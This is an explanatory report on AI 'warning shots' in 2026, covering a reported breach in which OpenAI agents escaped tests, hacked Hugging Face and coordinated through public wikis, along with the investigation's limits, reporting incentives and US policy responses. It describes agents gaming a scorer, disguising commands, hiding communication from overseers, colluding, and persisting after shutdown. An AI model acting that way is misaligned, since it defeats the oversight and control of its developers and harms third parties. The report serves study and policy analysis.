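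During the war that began in February 2026, a US strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed about 120 children. The severity of the incident is clear, but AI's role in it is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

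The strike's implications for the future depend on which of those causes mattered most. If the main problem was outdated intelligence, officers could have made the same mistake with paper maps. If the pace of targeting left people too little time to check, faster systems will make such strikes more common. Neither explanation involves a system disobeying its operators, so although the strike was the worst of these four events, it may be the weakest evidence about loss of control.

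### A warning shot is a conclusion

After Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", threatened some of its users in 2023, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern was replying to the many people who had said they would worry about AI once there was a warning shot, such as a model that tried to deceive people but did no real harm.

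A warning shot is an incident that reveals a danger without causing a disaster. Early attempts at deception will probably also be clumsy, because they will come from systems that are not yet good at it. These incidents will therefore tend to look harmless or even funny, and people may disagree about whether one is a warning or a bug that the company can quickly fix. Someone who promises to take the danger seriously after a warning shot has not committed to any standard of evidence, because they can decide afterward whether an incident counts.

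People disagree about what near misses show. Officers almost launched nuclear weapons several times during the Cold War. Some people conclude that the world was lucky, and others that the safeguards worked, since no city was hit. Gwern connects this to what accident investigators call the normalisation of deviance, in which a fault occurs, nothing bad follows, and staff gradually come to treat it as normal. Investigators of plane crashes and industrial explosions keep finding earlier warnings of this kind because people had good reasons to ignore them at the time.

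The argument is persuasive about the label but does not settle how strong the evidence is in a given case. An observation can support one conclusion better than another even when people resist that conclusion. Engineers can also learn how a failure happened, and reproduce it, even if no politicians are persuaded.

### Two observers and one incident

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the disagreement precise. Suppose two observers both think there is a 20 percent chance that AI is dangerous, in some sense they have agreed on. Then a company's agents break out of a test and hack another company. Each observer should update like this:

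odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the incident if AI is dangerous ÷ chance of the incident if it is not)

Suppose two observers each put the probability that AI is dangerous at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and then a company loses control of its AI software. The first observer thinks this incident is four times as likely if AI is dangerous, so the odds become 4 to 4, or 50 percent. The second thinks careless companies are equally likely to lose control of their software either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20 percent. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning or got a fact wrong. More detail about the incident will bring them closer only if it changes one of their likelihood ratios.

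People usually settle on a ratio after the event, when they already know which answer suits them. Suppose both observers write down their expectations in January. The first gives such an incident a 40 percent chance of happening within the year if AI is dangerous and 10 percent if it isn't. The second says 30 percent either way. If the incident happens, they still end up at 50 and 20 percent. But the first observer has also committed to lowering their estimate from 20 to about 14 percent if the year passes without an incident.

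The second observer has said in advance that this kind of incident will never change their mind, so the first can ask what would. The second might name agents that falsify their own records to mislead people, which they consider three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. If that happens, the second observer has to raise their probability that AI is dangerous to 43 percent, and can't decide afterwards that they had expected it all along.

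Two people who agree beforehand on what would count as an incident still won't arrive at the same estimate, but they will have less room to reinterpret the event. Legislators who write an incident trigger make such an agreement for everyone, so the wording has to be exact. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, agents falsified some of their records to fool an automated scorer rather than a person. An agreement that referred to misleading "people" would let both observers claim to have been right.

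### Three readings of the Hugging Face breach

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR and one of three outsiders who investigated the breach, called it "a major warning shot" and suspected it might be the last one. She had expected to find a few agents that had each escaped separately. Instead, she, Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt discovered that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

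The investigation also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their cybersecurity test was scored, so that they could trick the scorer. Until late August, most accounts said that they broke in to steal the answers, but they had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding each other. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI apparently had never switched on that check.

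Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents made it look as though they were running one command while running another. Cotra compared this with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, which mostly involved single agents editing a test or looking up an answer. To her, the incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover, which would begin with agents taking over the AI company. She expected agents to be able to maintain a hidden operation inside a company within another six months.

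Cotra's reading gives a high ratio to the cooperation and the concealment, which a takeover would require and a simple leak would not. The main reason to choose a lower ratio is that the conditions were unusual. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22 percent, and that OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can. The faked commands were small experiments, and Cotra accepts that the agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people. She finds little comfort in that, since they could probably have hidden if they had cared about human investigators.

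A second reading treats the breach as a one-off. OpenAI does not appear to have used that term in public, but some of its staff seem to have taken a similar view. According to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), some of the company's investigators wanted to look at a broader pattern but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. It also said that a separate episode on a German website was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach.

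The evidence for a pattern is strong. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. OpenAI's public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), has a section headed "An ecosystem of misalignment", which is hard to reconcile with an isolated incident. But related incidents are not independent pieces of evidence. If two incidents had separate causes and each had a likelihood ratio of 2, together they would raise an observer's confidence from 20 to 50 percent. If one training flaw caused both, the second would add much less. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit their environment and in some cases received rewards for it, which could be such a flaw.

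On the third reading, this was an ordinary security failure. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that talk of rogue agents helps the company, because it makes a series of management decisions look like an unforeseeable accident. They assemble a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures:

- On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, and did not shut it down.
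- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the evaluation could continue.
- On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator control of the shared software store. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests two days later.
- On 29 July, more than a week after OpenAI had confirmed its role, it found a last copy of the research model still running.

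OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The timeline is good evidence that competent managers could have prevented the breach. It is weaker evidence about the models, because poor containment explains how the agents got out but not why hundreds of them tried. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

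This reading is compatible with Cotra's because Nguyen and colleagues want to know who is responsible, while Cotra wants to know what the next generation of agents will do. Someone could accept the whole timeline and still be alarmed about future agents. They do disagree about what to fix first, and a company that only repaired its containment would be relying on it to hold agents that would still try to get out.

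A useful test is whether agents keep attacking their surroundings after the company improves their training. OpenAI's decoy tests, which Astra passed and GPT-5.6 Sol often failed, suggest that training can make a large difference. The results are some evidence against the simplest version of the alarming view, that each more capable model behaves worse, though they would be stronger evidence if outsiders had run the tests.

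### Who holds the evidence

Companies hold most of the evidence that could decide between these readings, and outsiders often learn of an incident late or by luck. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Fortune (2026) noted that neither company had given the exact date. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because OpenAI's agents happened to attack another company.

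The German episode shows how long agents can operate in public before being identified. In May, OpenAI's agents began using DseWiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit, to swap advice on cheating at tasks, getting round restrictions and hiding their activity. They made more than 15,000 edits. When the site's moderator started deleting their pages in June, the agents created backups. Researchers searching the internet for unauthorised agents identified the activity in late August. Their evidence was circumstantial but fairly convincing: about half the users had names suggesting OpenAI, much of the traffic came from a cloud service that the company sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards.

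Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks without disclosing it. OpenAI had sent the European Commission a report by 7 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. Two days later, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman described similar activity on other sites, which they considered closer to spam than to hacking.

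| Episode in 2026 | When it began | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised message boards inside OpenAI | By 26 May | OpenAI staff | 5 August |
| Messages on the German wiki | May | The site's moderator saw odd pages in June; outside researchers identified the agents in late August | 4 September |
| Breach of Hugging Face | About 11 July | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
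| Messages on more than 10 other websites | Earlier in the year | Six groups of outside investigators | 9 September |

Public records can also introduce errors. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which uses machine-written summaries, lists the wiki episode twice. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023. A trigger that counted entries by year would have counted this one episode twice, each time in the wrong year.

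Concealment also makes a lack of reported incidents less reassuring. The first observer in the example above should lower their estimate from 20 to 14 percent after a year without an incident. If companies hide half of all such incidents, a year without a public report should lower the estimate only to about 17 percent.

The dispute over OpenAI's inquiry grew worse at the start of October, when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Korbak said the company told him verbally that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email.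 She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked.

OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the breach. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeatedly denied punishing them for speaking out. Outsiders can't tell who is right because the company has not published its detailed reasons. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or give auditors less access. Roose and Newton later interviewed Korbak and Balesni in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (2026). Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an employee who notices the next incident will probably be more hesitant to tell an auditor.

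### What the outside investigators could see

In May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, based on access to the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, fabricated results and hid what they had done. These incidents make it hard to treat the July breach as unique, but nobody can calculate how often they occur without knowing how many tasks the agents performed.

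After the breach, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. It wanted to know what had motivated the agents, how training had produced those motives and whether the planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but the three investigators then spent six days at OpenAI. The table compares the access METR requested, as The Decoder summarises it, with the access the investigators got.

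| Access METR wanted | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only; the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents was off limits |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering slightly over 90 percent of agents' activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

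OpenAI set the dates and the questions. It excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of its own inquiry. It also excluded a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's infrastructure, which OpenAI described in its own technical report and in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Fortune (2026) reported that news about the German wiki had revived doubts about these terms.

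The terms affected which interpretation of the breach outsiders could check. The investigators could study how the agents reasoned and cooperated, which is the evidence behind Cotra's view. They could not assess the safeguards, so the case for an ordinary security failure still rests largely on what OpenAI chose to disclose. They also could not examine the agents' behaviour before and after the breach, which would have been the best way to test whether the breach was a one-off.

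OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. There was too much material for them to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse it, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. Its analysis often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

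OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps, as it had originally planned a two-day visit. The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the intrusion, and they received a much broader set only on the third visit. They then revised the report substantially because of the extra data. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, the public would have received a less accurate report with the same claim to independence.

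### Why penalties discourage reports

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators next time, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's disclosures had already led to inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, wants the government to examine systemic failures as a step towards regulation. These responses may be justified, but another company watching them would learn that disclosure brings investigations and calls for regulation.

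If a reported incident triggers a restriction, reporting becomes even more expensive. Suppose a restriction would cost a developer $100 million, and an incident it hides has a 10 percent chance of being discovered. If it reports the incident, it loses $100 million. If it hides the incident, it loses that amount plus a fine, but only if investigators find out. Hiding therefore has a lower expected cost unless the fine exceeds $900 million. With a fine of $1 million, New York's maximum for a first violation, reporting would pay only if the chance of discovery were above 99 percent. Some companies would report anyway, because they care about their reputations and many of their employees have consciences. Even so, better detection would probably encourage more reporting than a slightly larger fine.

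Aviation has worked for half a century to get near misses reported and shared. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same hill after the same misunderstanding about when they could descend. United had warned its pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976, the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead.

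NASA removes the names from pilots' reports before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA also learns of it another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents with or without the airline's consent, and lawyers can't use its accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. Pilots therefore have a reason to report near misses, but airlines can't use the reporting system to escape responsibility for a crash.

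An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system could protect a developer that promptly reported an agent's escape, and punish one that concealed it. It would also need to protect employees who want to report what their company would rather hide. Anonymity would be much harder to provide than in aviation, where thousands of crews fly similar aircraft. Only a few companies build frontier models, and anyone in the industry could guess which one had lost track of 1,200 agents. Using the protected reports directly as grounds for a restriction would also bring back the fear that kept pilots silent, so officials would need evidence from elsewhere, such as an investigation that the developer could not refuse.

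## When an incident leads to political action

Legislators can agree on the facts of an incident and still not act. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 alarmed lawmakers of both parties, but by late November Congress had passed no law in response. The month before the breach, the US government had restricted Anthropic's newest models three days after their release because of a demonstration that the public never saw. Political scientists have long tried to explain why some events change the law while others, often more destructive, lead only to hearings.

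### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon started from the fact that governments always face more problems than they have time for. In Kingdon's account, a major change becomes possible when people accept that there is a problem, experts have a workable solution ready, and the politics are favourable, for instance because new leaders have taken office. When these three "streams" meet, they open a "policy window", which usually closes soon. Kingdon called the people who use it policy entrepreneurs, and they often promote a solution for years before a suitable problem comes along.

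Thomas Birkland studied how hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents can open windows for policy change. A "focusing event" is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Officials therefore can't settle on a description of the problem before others hear about it. Groups that want change use the event to win supporters, and defenders of the existing policy have to explain why it failed. If no organised group is ready to push for change, even a very destructive event may lead to little more than relief money.

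A proposal has to be drafted before an incident because attention usually fades faster than people can write a law. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, using a draft that predated the disclosure. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu also listed several advocacy groups as supporters, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, so the bill had organised support from the first day. However, a bill drafted before an event may not fit it, and this one excludes structured testing, which is where the breach began.

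An incident trigger sets the response in advance, so responding to an incident takes much less political force. But legislators have to enact the trigger first, and they may need a focusing event to do that.

### Eight criteria for a warning shot

The August 2026 essay on warning shots, which discussed the attack on Minnesota's water utilities, has eight criteria for whether an event would lead to effective limits on AI development. The event should be:

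- likely, given what AI systems can do
- timely, so that governments can still prevent something worse
- visceral enough to make an impression
- sudden, so that people experience it as a single moment
- unexpected, so that they have to reconsider what they believed
- attributed to AI, whether or not AI really caused it
- a source of backlash against AI development, instead of enthusiasm for more
- matched by an available response, with a developed policy and people in a position to promote it

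The essay leaves the last criterion out of its verdicts because it depends on preparation more than on the event.

| Possible event | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic started with AI's help | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | Hard to attribute to AI; little backlash |
| AI in military command | Already happening | Secret and gradual; armies want more of it |
| Armed robots in war or policing | Visceral | Gradual; people may blame manufacturers or the police |
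| Much better drone software | Could alarm military leaders | Looks like a military opportunity |
| An AI-enabled attack on infrastructure | Likely, visceral and easier to attribute | May surprise few people; leads to calls for AI defences |

A pandemic would be hard to attribute to AI. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and scientists still disagree about its origin. A pathogen designed with AI might look natural. The company that hosts the model could search its logs, but it may keep old conversations only if its safeguards flagged them as dangerous. Safeguards that failed to stop a terrorist may also have failed to flag the conversation. Even if investigators proved that AI was involved, doctors would be using AI to look for treatments, and governments might reasonably conclude that they needed more of it.

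People have time to get used to each step in the military use of AI. In April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, but the media tend to cover such assaults as defence industry news. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting casualties by up to 30 percent, which other armies will see as a reason to buy them. Footage of armed robots confronting a crowd in a wealthy democracy would be more shocking, though viewers might blame the police department without thinking about AI developers.

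Attacks on infrastructure are the most likely to lead to political action, particularly if they disrupt everyday life. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages and panic buying, and the White House got involved. The attacks on Ukraine's power grid were more technically sophisticated but got little attention outside the security community.

The essay concludes that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response. Its writers already favour an immediate halt to frontier development, so they set a high bar for "adequate", which a law that only tightened cybersecurity would not meet. Requiring every criterion also makes any single event unlikely to qualify. If an event had an independent 70 percent chance of meeting each of the eight criteria, it would have only about a 6 percent chance of meeting them all. With ten such events, the chance that at least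 one would meet all eight rises to 45 percent, provided that people don't get used to them. These numbers are illustrative, and the criteria surely overlap, but the calculation shows why the number of incidents matters as well as how well each one meets the criteria.

### Four cases from history

A separate survey of past disasters and crises used Kingdon's framework to study when such events lead to international agreements. The cases were chosen because they are well documented and often come up in debates about AI. The survey identified five conditions that seem to make an agreement more likely. The table summarizes the main cases.

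| Case | Institution in place | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Politics aligned | Solution ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only for the US | US reforms, no treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Pandemic Agreement, 2025, without enforcement |

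People who expect a disaster to bring regulation often cite Chernobyl. The Soviet government tried to conceal the accident, but two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, and Sweden demanded an explanation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had nuclear experts, lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union as a member. Within five months governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of accidents and one on assistance. The accident's severity alone can't explain this response, because the Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum rating and led only to a non-binding action plan.

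Three Mile Island released hardly any radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident, had opened 12 days earlier and added to their fear. The American nuclear industry then set up its own inspection body, which became the model for an international one after Chernobyl. So an incident that doesn't lead to a treaty can still lead to a solution that is ready to use after the next incident.

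COVID-19 killed far more people than the other events but produced a weaker agreement than Chernobyl did. The earlier SARS outbreak had led governments to revise the International Health Regulations in 2005, and after Ebola in 2014 experts called for better preparation. The pandemic treaty took more than three years to negotiate, and the United States is not taking part. Governments disputed the origin of the virus, and rich countries bought up vaccines for their own citizens.

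With four main cases and five conditions, the survey can't show which conditions matter. Anyone judging today whether the politics of 1986 were "aligned" already knows that the treaties passed, which makes it tempting to answer yes. The survey presents its conditions as a rough map, not a predictive model. Its warning about institutions is still useful, because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, a body with technical knowledge that rival governments trust and that can convene them.

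### The ozone hole as a measurement

The ozone case shows that governments can act on instrument readings and a predicted danger to health, without waiting for a visible catastrophe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers successfully lobbied against regulation for about ten years. Then scientists measured a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Countries have since phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

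Much of the preparation was already done. The UN Environment Programme had built a forum for negotiations, and its director, Mostafa Tolba, brokered the compromises. DuPont, a leading chemical company, had developed profitable substitutes for CFCs and switched from opposing regulation to supporting it. The Reagan administration usually disliked regulation, but Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing and pushed for a strong treaty. The treaty began with limits that governments could tighten later and used trade sanctions to discourage countries from staying out.

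DuPont could give up CFCs and keep its customers because it could sell them substitutes. AI developers have no comparable substitute, so a company that stopped building more capable models would probably lose customers to one that continued. A government that wants industry support for AI limits would have to offer something else, such as an assurance that competitors will face the same limits.

The ozone readings also differed from a metric trigger, since no government had promised to act when ozone fell to a given level. They resembled a focusing event in some ways, because the discovery was sudden and surprising, and a hole in the sky was easy to picture. The same loss, reported as a slightly lower number each year, might have had much less effect. The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that a measurement can lead governments to act before a disaster, but weaker evidence that crossing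 an expected threshold would do so.

### Washington after the breach

The Hugging Face breach met several of the essay's criteria. The news was sudden, and attribution was unusually clear because OpenAI admitted responsibility. A bill was nearly ready. But nobody lost water or power, and the victim was a technology company that most voters had probably never heard of.

Congress responded mainly by writing more bills. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that senators expected none of three proposals to advance: John Kennedy's mandatory shutdown mechanism, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, and Josh Hawley's safety bill.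 Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window to act before the November elections "essentially shut".

The Senate blocked Kennedy's bill that month. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House bill under which the government's standards institute would write guidelines for tracking AI agents and verifying who runs them. Giella found little movement towards making any of this federal law. The reporting laws in California and New York predate the breach.

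Politics was the main obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) points to a lack of consensus and President Trump's opposition to regulation. The administration preferred voluntary arrangements. A 2 June order asked companies to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before wider release so it could assess the models' hacking abilities, and the White House later invited companies to discuss a framework for these reviews. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but expected progress to be slow.

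On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Sam Altman declined an invitation to testify. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. The law professor Paul Ohm suggested holding developers liable, even without proof of intent or negligence, when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Several senators worried more about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China would let rogue agents operate freely, given how tightly its government controls the internet.

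In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which may help once the new members take their seats in January. Lieu will then join the House leadership, and Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting a second bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. But Trump has threatened to veto Democratic legislation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that this leaves room only for a light-touch law. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so supporters of anything stricter will need many Republican votes or another change in the political mood.

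### Lawsuits under existing law

Existing laws let some people act without waiting for Congress. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked for a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

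California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a suit against OpenAI on 16 November. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta argues that the company's practices are a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change them and give up any resulting profits. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

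If either suit succeeds, a court could restrict OpenAI because of an incident, even though no legislature has written an incident trigger. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and a judge would have to decide how nuisance law applies to training a model. Developers can't easily plan around a rule like that. Ohm told the hearing's reporter that existing law would produce a lot of confusing cases and that a clear statute would be better.

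### What the polls measured

The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act rely heavily on one poll figure. Lieu's office announced that 86 percent of voters support "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability", and Lieu (2026) repeated the figure in August in *AI is already too powerful*. It comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 10 and 11 June. That was about six weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the survey can't show how voters reacted to it.

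The survey measured agreement that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", without specifying a mechanism. The results are decent evidence of support for the part of the bill that makes companies keep the ability to shut their systems down. The question didn't suggest that the Secretary of Homeland Security might be the one to shut them down, so the results provide very little evidence about support for the emergency power.

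People also agree more easily with a statement that mentions no drawbacks. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. When the institute made people choose between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66 percent chose the standards and 21 percent the ban. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no regulation, people chose the ban by 63 to 17 percent. The forced choices are a better guide to what voters would accept, and they still show wide support for regulation. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent.

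Public concern about AI was growing well before the summer. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. In September, Common Dreams reported a poll in which 72 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans supported a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar against developing superintelligence. The polls asked different questions, so comparing them can't show how the breach affected opinion. They do suggest that a lack of public support was not what stopped Congress, since voters can favour a rule by a large margin and still vote on other issues.

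### Whether to wait for a warning shot

Some campaigners openly hope for a small AI disaster because they think nothing else will persuade politicians. They can point to Chernobyl and to the breach, which led to a hearing and lawsuits within four months. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the senators that the recent incidents "are our warning shots" and that people may be less lucky next time.

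Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks waiting for a disaster is callous and bad strategy. Elmore imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and lets several thousand patients die because it decided this would minimise suffering and costs. One hospital blames a power failure, another blames a faulty software update, and relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

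In Elmore's model, a warning shot works only on someone who already knows what such an event would mean, recognises it quickly and sees what to do next. Elmore's own warning shot was ChatGPT. Elmore knew enough linguistics and computer science to see what a talking computer implied, and quit an unrelated job and started the campaign group within months. Most people who tried ChatGPT did nothing similar. On this view, campaigners should spend their time explaining the danger now, because that would also make a later incident persuasive.

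This seems to conflict with the August essay's view that a warning shot should be unexpected. Both can be right if people understand what an event would imply but don't expect it to happen soon. One reader replied to Elmore that campaigners who expect rare chances to act should prepare by keeping finished proposals ready and protecting their credibility, even if that somewhat reduces their influence today. Elmore agreed and saw no conflict between this and steady persuasion.

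Some people argue, more optimistically, that steady attention could lead to political action without a disaster. They note that concern has grown for years and sped up in 2026, and that statements by researchers, job losses and fairly harmless incidents can all add to it. They also think AI differs from the usual examples of regulation after a disaster, because unsafe factories rarely endanger the politicians who ignore them, while an AI catastrophe could kill everyone. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one.

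The nuclear comparison is only partly encouraging. Before the first detonation, governments that understood the danger raced to build the bomb. Afterwards, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament, but they couldn't agree on the details. Events in 2026 support the optimists more on public opinion than on legislation. Most voters already wanted stricter rules in June, and a serious incident in July still didn't lead to a federal law.

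### Misdirected responses and habituation

An incident can also produce a strong response to the wrong problem. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the United States responded to the attacks of September 2001 partly by overthrowing Iraq's government, which was largely unrelated to them. Some officials had already wanted to do this, so they had a proposal ready. After COVID-19, most research that makes viruses more dangerous continued, although governments could have restricted it even without knowing whether a laboratory had caused the pandemic.

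Public concern about AI could be misdirected in a similar way because it covers so many issues. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 percent of Americans oppose new data centres in their area and that 41 percent of workers worry about losing their jobs or some of their hours to AI. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by blocking a local data centre, which would do little about agents that escape from tests. Bill Gates thinks the kill-switch debate is also misdirected. He told NBC that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring.

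People can also gradually get used to incidents. CSIS, a Washington think tank, noted that Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all reported similar incidents within about a month of OpenAI's disclosure. The companion page argues that people once expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its makers or tried to escape. When models first did so, the cases were rare and came from contrived experiments, so most people dismissed them. Each later attempt is less newsworthy, even though it shows slightly more capability.

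Journalists need something new, but a lawyer or regulator can build a case from many similar incidents if somebody keeps a record of them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. A company can explain away one loss of control as bad luck much more easily than 80.

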